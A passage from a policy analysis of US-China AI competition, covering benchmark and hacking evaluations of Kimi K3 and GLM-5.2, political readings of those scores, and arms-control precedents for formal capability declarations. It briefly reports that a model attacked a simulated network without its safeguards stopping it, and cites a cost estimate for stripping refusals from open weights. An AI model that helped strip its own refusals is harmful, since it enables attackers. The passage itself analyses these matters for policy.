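Kimi K3 still did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the network. The one complete attack showed that Kimi K3 could successfully attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help once it had a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. But the exercise was easier than a real attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

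The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They tested the model a week before anyone could download the weights, and could run only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted it. They tested the American models with the online filters off, and did not name the leading ones. Those unnamed models averaged 76 per cent on ExploitBench, while even Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview had scored only 57 per cent in CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2. The unnamed models must have been stronger at this test or run under better conditions, and readers could not tell whether ordinary customers could buy them.

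### What each side did with the results

Lutnick posted that CAISI's report showed Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", and credited American innovators. The report covered only hacking, where Kimi K3 was far behind. Six days earlier, Sacks had also generalized from one skill, treating Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding as a sign that the United States could lose the whole AI race.

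Commentators disagreed just as widely. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who put the gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks". Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, with a median guess of six, and warned readers not to judge the model only by its strengths. The choice of index explains much of this difference, because Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's index than on Epoch AI's. Mowshowitz's estimate has held up better. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report from 15 September, reported that Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index after two months of new American models.

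China's government used the short gap as a defence against the charge of copying. On 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the ministry complained that Washington had ignored the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases and that some Chinese models already led the world. It named front-end coding as an area of success. It also alleged that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and asked Washington to strengthen dialogue on AI.

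The timing argument is partly persuasive. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for fewer than three weeks when Moonshot released Kimi K3, because a US order had taken Fable 5 offline in June. That is too short to train a model of Kimi K3's size from Fable's answers alone, but perhaps long enough to improve one that was nearly finished. The rankings provide little evidence either way, because they measure a model's abilities and not how its developer achieved them.

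*Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, relied on rankings anyway. Quoting the American analyst Nathan Lambert, it listed Kimi K3 as second on the Vals AI Index, third on Artificial Analysis's ranking and first on Arena's front-end ranking. It argued that a copied model could not have done so well. Neither the newspaper nor the ministry mentioned the hacking assessment, published days earlier. Both governments mainly quoted tests on which their own country's models had done well.

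The Americans who quoted Chinese successes generally wanted Washington to change a policy. On 29 July the Republican senator Tom Cotton wrote to Lutnick that progress in Chinese models "highlights alarming gaps". In the letter, published by his office as *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), he accepted that the United States leads in the most advanced closed models, but worried more that customers were choosing Chinese models as a "good enough" alternative. He asked for strict controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a ban on all government contractors using Chinese models, and support for American open models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

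By contrast, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee, treated much the same evidence of a small gap between Chinese and American AI as a reason to produce more public information about it. Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 13 August that China might be only three to six months behind, and asked how the department planned to measure the danger while CAISI had no permanent director. CAISI had lost one leader in April after four days and another in July after three months. Khanna also asked why officials had reportedly blocked some of CAISI's assessments, and why it had stopped publishing results on propaganda in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the AI Action Plan.

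### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their committees had opened the investigation in April. They used Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere, as case studies. They found, for example, that Airbnb used versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handled about 80,000 customer conversations a day.

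The chairmen used performance evidence first to explain why American companies use Chinese AI. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that they cited an independent ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. An American company that wants a cheap model it can run and modify itself therefore has good reason to pick a Chinese one. The ranking suits the chairmen's purpose because it compares the models such a company would be choosing between. A ranking that included closed models would have made the United States look stronger, but it would not have explained that choice.

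The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee also use the evidence to warn of danger. In the report's foreword, they write that the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas such as hacking. They refer to a new open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST judged the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

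By the foreword's dates, the lag was about five months instead of six. That is a small change, and CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months at hacking. The chairmen's stronger argument is that anyone could now download a model this capable. According to Bot Mutiny, they estimated that someone could spend $4,400 to cut the model's refusals from about 95 per cent of dangerous requests to between 3 and 6 per cent. An attacker with such a model is just as dangerous to a hospital or a bank even if American companies have a better one. The September result also gave Lutnick less reason to be reassured by Kimi K3's low scores, which he had quoted only two months earlier.

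The chairmen attribute much of China's progress to copying, citing a September advisory in which US security agencies said that six leading Chinese developers had run large distillation campaigns. Their twelve recommendations, some of which Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises, include

- an American initiative to build competitive open-weight models,
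- a standard for recording where a model came from, and a list of the AI components in each product,
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure,
- systematic government evaluation of Chinese models.

The ban would apply to a Chinese model regardless of its scores, so a wider gap would not loosen it. Systematic evaluation would give Washington a steadier measure than the occasional CAISI report, and it would add to the public record if the government published the results. The chairmen put some of their evidence in a classified annex.

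### The talks of 2026

Despite the accusation in April, the two presidents met when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two governments had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. The previous round of talks, in 2024, had led to an agreement on keeping human control over nuclear weapons, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* in the newsletter AI Safety in China. Bessent said the new talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

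That aim does not depend on who is ahead, since an attacker could use a powerful model from either country. Bessent described the agenda similarly at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in late August. Neither statement cites a measured American lead as a reason to talk. He did bring up competition on 8 September, but to rule out slowing down. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes him as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Public estimates make this argument easier to believe. If China is about five months behind, a longer pause by American companies alone would erase the lead.

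Some Chinese writers used what they knew of American models to argue for cooperation. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, appeared on the first day of Trump's visit. It cited Mythos to argue that AI was advancing quickly and that only the two countries together could manage the risks. Knowledge of American models also caused fear. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could help hostile groups find and exploit weaknesses in software.

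Before the September talks, both governments floated ideas that came close to exchanging test results. According to the Center for American Progress, Reuters reported that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that companies in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent them. The Center also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. In a post that many observers took as a statement of Beijing's conditions, the state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States first investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits.

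Joint testing would have gone further than the dialogue and incident channel that the governments announced in September. Proposals to exchange evaluation methods have come mostly from scholars. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, for instance, proposed sharing them but warned that China would not accept a risk assessment system defined by the United States alone.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Voice of America reported that Bessent claimed the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side's written statements mentioned such an agreement. Guardrails might one day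 include shared tests, but neither government's public statements after Shenzhen committed it to exchanging results.

### Calm or alarm

The joint assessment of 23 July is the strongest evidence for a calming effect. A week after headlines said that America's lead had vanished, this official, public measurement showed a large American lead in the subject that worried security officials most. The administration also refrained from restricting Chinese open models that summer. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported in the week of the assessment that the White House was defending open models in general while attacking alleged theft. But the Center for American Progress attributes the restraint to resistance from American technology companies, many of which use these models. The scores may have made restraint easier to defend without causing it.

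The case for the opposite effect is that people like Sacks and Cotton used Chinese scores to argue for looser rules at home and tighter controls on China. Yet looser rules did not clearly follow. Even if Kimi K3 pushed Washington to race, it did not stop the government from producing a framework for reviewing models before release. Sacks complained about federal approval of new models on 17 July, and the framework is dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny. The Center for American Progress describes the framework as, in practice, a secret licensing system that exempts Chinese open-weight models.

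The order of events suggests that most officials had made up their minds before Kimi K3 came out in July. The White House had accused China of large-scale copying in April, the House committees had begun their investigation that month, and the two presidents had agreed to talk in May. Kimi K3 gave everyone new evidence and probably added some urgency, but each of these policies was under way before the model had a score. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary, warned that a crackdown on Chinese models would undo progress in safety talks with Beijing. There was no general crackdown that summer, and the governments announced their dialogue in September, so nobody can tell whether the warning was right.

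Kimi K3's scores are also hard to separate from its price and its open-weight release. Cotton and the House chairmen worried about American companies adopting Chinese AI, and a closed, expensive model with the same results would have troubled them less. A more accurate estimate of the gap would not have removed this concern, since a customer who wants something "good enough" does not need the best model. Such an estimate might do more to calm an official who fears that China is about to pull ahead.

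Politicians who cited falling share prices as proof of a Chinese breakthrough were using even weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies in the Philadelphia chip index lost $2.2 trillion in value over July, but Nvidia and Broadcom rose. Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026) listed several causes besides Kimi K3, including heavy spending by Google's parent company and the stock market debut of a Chinese memory chip maker. If investors had mainly concluded that good AI now needed fewer advanced chips, Nvidia should have been among the biggest losers, as it was after R1.

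Two large episodes, R1 and Kimi K3, are too few to estimate how much a ranking changes policy. Both came during disputes over chips and trade that would have continued without them. So far, public scores have most clearly affected the arguments people make. A journalist used them to check Lutnick's general claim against a report about hacking alone, and Beijing used them to answer an accusation of theft by citing a release date.

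Chinese developers have begun to use the public frontier as a limit too. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A company can avoid extending that frontier only if it knows roughly where it is. The week before, China's government had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, and restrictions on AI tools that find security flaws. The draft cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, which both governments had by then publicly named as a danger.

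## What a formal declaration would add

One way to find out what a declaration would add is to draft the form and fill in as much as possible without any government's help. The table shows the result for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as of May 2026. Its eight fields cover what an official in Washington or Beijing might reasonably ask. "Public" means somebody has published the answer, "estimated" means outsiders can work it out only roughly, and "unknown" means they have little evidence about it.

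| Field | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 24 April 2026 (public) | 23 April 2026 (public) |
| General score, CAISI's combined rating | 800, give or take 28 (public) | 1,260, give or take 28 (public) |
| Held-out score, PortBench | 44% (public) | 78% (public) |
| Cyber score, CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated) | 71% (public) |
| Training compute | Calculable from the model's size and training text (estimated) | Harder to calculate, because the size is secret (estimated) |
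| Developer's strongest unreleased model | Unknown | Unknown |
| Date of first internal use | Unknown | Perhaps two to six months before release (estimated) |
| Military use | Unknown | Unknown |

Seven of the sixteen entries are public. CAISI supplied all the scores, so neither government had to ask the other for them. V4-Pro's hacking score counts as an estimate because CAISI worked it out from only part of the test.

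Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. Outsiders usually estimate it by allowing six operations for every parameter the model uses and every token it trains on. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty estimates that R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. The method therefore works well enough when a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training text. Nobody outside OpenAI can count GPT-5.5's parameters, so outsiders have to estimate its training compute from guesses about hardware and spending.

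The estimated date of GPT-5.5's first internal use is even less certain, because it assumes that OpenAI followed the pattern of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which staff had for two to six months before the public got that model or a similar one. The companies' links to armed forces are partly public, since OpenAI has a Pentagon contract and Chinese military tenders have mentioned DeepSeek. But neither fact shows whether any soldier has used V4-Pro or GPT-5.5. Some of these answers may already be in a contract notice or company statement that no tracker has collected.

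A declaration could add most in the last four rows and least on the held-out score. Beijing could not have declared V4-Pro's result on PortBench, because only CAISI has the tasks, and they would no longer be held out if CAISI shared them.

A government would also have to account for every developer in its country. If the United States had declared its strongest unreleased model in May 2026, it would have had to mention Mythos Preview, whose scores Anthropic had already published. The Chinese government would have wanted to know whether any American company had a stronger model.

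### Three cases in which outsiders already had figures

In June 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons. American intelligence had estimated Soviet numbers for years, but the Soviet government had traditionally published almost nothing about these forces until it supplied its own count for the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' website (FAS, 1979) reproduces the figures the two sides agreed on for November 1978 and the statement the Soviet delegation signed in June.

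| Soviet weapons | 1 November 1978 | 18 June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for long-range land-based missiles | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| Of these, for missiles with several warheads | 576 | 608 |
| Missile launchers on submarines | 950 | 950 |
| Of these, for missiles with several warheads | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 156 | 156 |

The totals stayed the same, but the number of launchers for missiles with several warheads rose by 48 in less than eight months. The signed figures gave both governments an agreed starting point. The Soviet total of 2,504 was 254 above the 2,250 that the treaty would have allowed from 1985, so both knew how much Moscow would have to cut. Under the text that Law Insider reproduces, the two sides would also maintain the figures at each regular session of a joint commission. The signed figures do not show how accurate the earlier American estimates had been.

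According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty relied on each side checking these numbers by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, rather than by sending inspectors into the other country. The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on verification, argued that the United States needed to detect a secret attempt to deploy enough weapons to matter strategically, along with lesser signs that Moscow meant to abandon the limits, but did not need to catch every small breach.

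The treaty failed despite having good figures. FAS recounts that President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both sides still agreed to respect the limits, until President Reagan accused Moscow of violations and abandoned the limits in 1986. One of his charges was that the Soviet Union had exceeded its permitted number of missiles and bombers. It is easier to make such a charge precise when both sides have agreed on how many there were to begin with.

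Declared figures caused more trouble in Vienna, where NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began talks in 1973 on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in central Europe. According to *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981), NATO opened with estimates of 925,000 ground troops for the Pact and 777,000 for itself. In June 1976, the Pact presented official figures for the first time, declaring 805,000 ground troops. NATO's updated estimate was more than 150,000 higher.

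This difference mattered because the two sides were discussing a common ceiling of about 700,000 soldiers. The Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 by its own figures and more than 260,000 by NATO's. The two sides exchanged more detailed data in 1978 and updated all their data in 1980, but the gap stayed at about 150,000.

Brady suggests that the sides may have been counting different people. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone doing a job that normally belongs to ground forces. Müller and Albert (2020), in *Whose balance?*, write that the Soviets fudged the numbers to make the two sides look equal. Both explanations may be right, since a flexible counting rule makes it easy to reach the total one wants. NATO asked for figures on individual divisions to settle the matter. The Pact replied that NATO was using the dispute to find out how the Pact's forces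 were organised.

By the late 1970s, the argument over data had deadlocked the talks, though the two sides also disagreed about limits on the West German army and about inspection. The declared figures gave each side an official position to defend. According to Müller and Albert, neither side had seriously disputed who had the larger conventional forces before the talks began. The dispute began once the size of each side's cuts depended on the answer.

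The Pact published figures again in January 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reported that they showed "rough parity" and that the Pact meant them to counter NATO's recent estimates. The Pact's figures still differed a good deal from NATO's, especially on NATO's own strength. Yet an American official called them "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. The two sides signed a treaty in 1990. By then, both wanted an agreement and had shifted their attention from soldiers to major weapons such as tanks.

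For its Register of Conventional Arms, the United Nations asks its members each year to report how many major weapons they exported and imported. Reporting is voluntary and covers seven main categories, including battle tanks, warships and missiles. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compiles a separate database of arms transfers from open sources. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs links to SIPRI's database from its page on the Register.

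Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, checked one year's reports against each other and against outside sources. Outsiders already knew most of what the reports contained, but France, for example, listed more than 600 armoured vehicles sent to nine countries, in numbers nobody had disclosed before. Over the years, even China and Russia have reported transfers that outsiders could not easily have found elsewhere.

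The reports were also incomplete. Russia left out up to 15 fighter aircraft and up to 15 attack helicopters delivered to Egypt, although its president's office had reported the deliveries. The United States omitted 18 attack helicopters sent to South Korea. China reported exporting missiles or launchers to Pakistan but entered the number as "Not declared".

Exporters and importers both file reports, so readers can compare the two accounts of a transfer. For 2017, exporters listed 81 transfers to countries that had also reported, and only 20 matched an importer's entry. Some mismatches are innocent. The United States, for example, does not count leased weapons as transfers, while the countries that lease them from it often do. Wezeman, who works at SIPRI, thinks the Register matters less because it reveals new facts than because its entries carry the weight of official government statements.

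### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments command their troops and missiles and license arms exports, but most leading AI models belong to companies. To declare what these companies have, Washington or Beijing would first have to require them to disclose it.

Even the developer may not know what to report. Shoker and colleagues point out that a new model's abilities are not obvious after training, and that further testing often reveals more of them. A company can therefore underestimate its own model in good faith, whereas a general knows how many launchers are in the field. Scores also depend on how testers run the model. AI capability is more like the troop numbers in the Vienna talks than the missile launchers in SALT II, because satellites cannot count it and each side can interpret the counting rules in its own favor.

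Others can also copy a model while its owner keeps it. Once DeepSeek posted V4-Pro's weights, the Pentagon could have the same model as the Chinese army. A Chinese declaration that listed V4-Pro would show what a Chinese company had built, but not which capabilities China had that America lacked.

The Register can compare exporters' reports with importers', but no second country normally reports on an AI model, so declarations of models would lack this check. One country often sells chips to another, however, so a declaration of computing power could be checked against both countries' records, at least for legal sales.

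AI also changes faster than armies. Soviet missile totals did not change between November 1978 and June 1979. Over a similar length of time before May 2026, the American AI frontier rose by roughly 460 points on CAISI's scale.

### What each benefit would require

The most important benefit of a declaration is that it could cover unreleased models, which leaderboards cannot test. Each government could require companies to report these models and share some of that information with the other. But neither government has a reliable list, because existing rules require companies to disclose little about models that only their staff use.

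Each government would therefore have to require domestic developers to report to it before it could fill in the form. It would also need to define "unreleased model", because developers save many versions during training. One workable rule might cover any version that staff use regularly and that beats the country's best released model on an agreed test. A developer could avoid such a rule by not running the test, so the rule would also have to require testing.

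A declaration would also make a government answerable for the statement. When MiniMax announces that its M4 model has broken encryption schemes, the Chinese government does not have to vouch for the claim. If its foreign ministry signed the same statement, the government would find it harder to disown. If the ministry said in March that no Chinese developer had such a model and MiniMax released one in April, American officials could ask what had happened. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, so a government could be in breach even if nobody had proved its original statement false.

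A declaration works only if the official who signs it has authority over the companies and gets accurate information from them. CAISI could help write an American declaration, but a more senior official would have to sign it.

Two governments could also agree on shared definitions, which public trackers now choose for themselves. In mid-2026, China was about one month or about five months behind, depending on the source, even when the sources assessed the same model in the same week. A declaration could fix the test, the software, the amount of computing the model may use and the date. The governments would need to settle these rules before exchanging results. The parties to the Vienna talks exchanged totals first and then spent years arguing over whom to count.

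In a Cold War dispute over medium-range nuclear weapons, the totals depended heavily on which weapons each side counted. In 1981, as Müller and Albert recount, a Soviet official listed 1,031 missiles and bombers for NATO and 1,055 for the Soviet Union. American officials, counting a different set of systems, put the totals at 924 for NATO and 2,480 for the Soviet Union. The sides signed a treaty in 1987, after Moscow accepted the Western view of which weapons to include. Agreed definitions in AI would probably require a similar concession. Washington would favour hard tests of hacking and long programming jobs, where its models lead, while Beijing would have reason to prefer mathematics and everyday tasks.

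Müller and Albert argue more generally that rivals who begin negotiating over a balance of power quarrel about it more at first, because they now need to agree on what the balance is. Talks can later produce that agreement. If this also holds for AI, the first American and Chinese declarations could easily set off more accusations than Kimi K3's scores did.

Formal declarations would add continuity, which would matter if Chinese companies stopped releasing weights or American ones stopped publishing scores. Trackers can't make companies continue, but a government that has promised a report by a fixed date can't withhold it without openly breaking that promise. Participation can still fall. According to Wezeman, 124 states reported to the UN Register for 2001, its best year, but only 48 did so for 2017. The Arms Trade Treaty legally requires its members to report nearly the same data, and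 61 per cent of them had reported for 2017 by March 2019, compared with 25 per cent of UN members for the Register.

A binding duty to report thus seems to help, although states that accept one may have been more willing to report anyway. A missing report would be more serious in an exchange between two countries than in one among 193. If one side failed to report, the other could withhold its own report in response, and the exchange could stop within a year.

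Some questions need a private channel. Officials who doubt a leaderboard score can write to the operator, but the operator cannot tell them what the Chinese army does with the model. Some results are too dangerous to publish, such as scores on the classified hacking test that the US government set up in June 2026. SALT II's joint commission gave the United States and the Soviet Union a regular place to raise changes in the data. The Arms Trade Treaty lets a government share its report only with other members, and four did so for 2017.

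The channel would also need technical staff. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, recommend bringing more scientists and technical experts into unofficial talks, which would help officials prepare. A drawback of confidential declarations is that nobody outside the two governments could correct a mistake in them.

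### What declarations could cost

The most obvious drawback of a declaration is that it can expose secrets. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, describe several ways a rival could use knowledge of a country's AI. A rival that learned the country was very good at defending its computers could build better attacks or compete in some other way. A rival that learned the AI running a power grid was unreliable could attack the grid. Less uncertainty about military abilities could also encourage bolder action. Guest and Williams were writing about leaks from unofficial talks, but most of these harms could follow from a deliberate declaration too.

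The usual remedy is to let governments omit some information. Reports under the Arms Trade Treaty, for example, may exclude commercially sensitive or national security information (Stimson Center, 2025). Governments tend to use such exemptions on the subjects that rivals care about most. Sweden reported one export and one import of missiles or launchers for 2017 and marked the quantities "Classified". Britain and Japan, usually among the most open countries, withheld the size of their missile stocks. Wezeman thinks this is because ammunition reveals more than tanks or ships do about a country's ability to fight.

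Governments would probably leave cyber scores and military use blank in an AI declaration with the same exemption. Even a blank can be informative. China's "Not declared" entry confirmed, without giving a number, that it had exported something in that category to Pakistan. Governments could also declare a range instead of a score, such as whether an internal model is above or below the best public one at hacking.

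Another objection is that a declared score gives a rival a target to beat. Declaring scores for released models would add little, because Chinese and American developers already publish comparisons with each other's products, but an unreleased model's score would be a new target. Researchers have not settled whether disclosing it would speed up a race. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which it does so only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Both mathematical models rely on strong assumptions about how developers behave.

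Disclosure could also slow a race if a government had been overestimating its rival. If China declared that it had no model better than its public ones, American officials might feel less hurried, provided they believed it. But if Washington revealed a model far ahead of anything public, Beijing might speed up. Neither government can be sure of the effect before they exchange the first declarations, because it depends on what those declarations contain.

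False statements are a more serious problem, because nobody outside a company can run its internal models. Soviet practice suggests that invention may not be the main danger. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Soviet leaders rarely published figures they knew to be false, preferring to release a fraction of the truth or say nothing. Exceptions included the disastrous harvest of 1932. The article also describes how hard it was for Soviet leaders to regain trust when they wanted to be honest about defence spending.

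A government wanting to mislead could declare its second-best model, or a version with a weak score. The other side's intelligence services might notice but not want to reveal how they knew. According to Baker and colleagues, many of the tools for checking the model directly do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is somewhat more hopeful, because inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology, but neither government seems likely to invite them soon.

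Testers could partly check a declaration if the model were later released. Suppose Beijing declared in May that the country's best internal model scored 900 on an agreed scale, and its developer released that model in September. Testers could then compare its measured score with the declared one. Training may have improved the model in between, so a higher score would not prove a lie, but large and repeated differences would make the declarations less credible. This check fails for models that companies never release. For those, the CIA's old standard is more realistic than certainty. A declaration can still be useful if the other side would probably notice a lie big enough to change its plans.

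Lastly, companies might publish less once disclosure became official. A government could ask them to withhold results so that it had something to trade, or their lawyers might prefer a confidential report to a public one. States' arms reports suggest this could happen. Wezeman found that 18 UN members reported to the Arms Trade Treaty for 2017 but not to the UN Register, although the two ask for nearly the same information and these states had already collected it.

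That was a choice by governments, which gain little from publicity. AI companies have stronger reasons to keep publishing because they need customers and investors. SIPRI's database has also survived alongside official reporting for decades. The agreement could reduce the remaining risk by stating that a declaration does not replace public results, and that neither government will ask companies to withhold scores they would otherwise release. That promise would be hard to enforce for a model with dangerous abilities, because a government may have good reasons to keep it secret.

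### Cheaper ways to get some of the benefits

Officials can comment on public figures without an agreement. *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned* (1976), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press, describes an example. At a press conference in Vienna that December, the chief Dutch delegate, Willem de Vos van Steenwijk, corrected figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. He said the institute's figure of 800,000 for NATO's ground troops was too high and put the true number at about 770,000. He also said its estimate of 925,000 for the communist side was too low.

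An American official could similarly say that Epoch AI's estimate of the gap was about right, or that it missed something important. This would take almost no effort and would give trackers a useful correction. Yet de Vos van Steenwijk spoke for one side in a dispute, and both corrections supported NATO's case that the Pact had more troops. Officials who comment only when they like the result, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did with Kimi K3's hacking scores, add little to the record.

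Wider access for testers would do more to make the scores reliable. Chinese government evaluators could test American models without the filters that block dangerous requests, and CAISI could test Qwen4-Max without sending its secret tasks to ordinary company servers. Neither side is likely to trust the other that far. A testing office in a third country might be more acceptable, especially if it wrote its own questions and reported only the results. The office would give Beijing independent evidence about American models, which it mostly lacks now.

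Funding independent trackers is probably the best use of a small budget. Few benchmarks have results from a single tester who ran every model in a comparable way, and money for computing and staff could fix much of that within months. The money would have to come from several countries or from foundations, because readers in Beijing would be wary of a tracker that depended on the US government.

| Benefit | Official comment | Wider tester access | Support for trackers | Formal declaration |
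|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers unreleased models | Only if officials choose to | If developers admit testers early | No | Yes, if companies must report them |
| Makes a government answerable | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Provides common definitions | No | For the tests used | For the tests used | If governments agree on them first |
| Continues if companies publish less | No | While access lasts | Partly, through paid services | While both sides keep reporting |
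| Gives a private channel | No | For test results | No | Yes |

Testers and trackers could do nearly everything that a declaration could for released models, at less cost and with less reason for anyone to doubt the results. A useful declaration could therefore be short, since governments gain little by telling each other scores that outsiders can measure. Each government could state whether any developer in its country has a model clearly stronger than the best released one and, if so, when staff began using it, which dangerous abilities it has, and whether the armed forces use it.

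Even this short form would be an uneven trade, because Washington would probably have more to reveal than Beijing. Beijing would have to offer something else in return. It could, for example, give notice before its main developers stop releasing weights, so that American testers have time to arrange another form of access.
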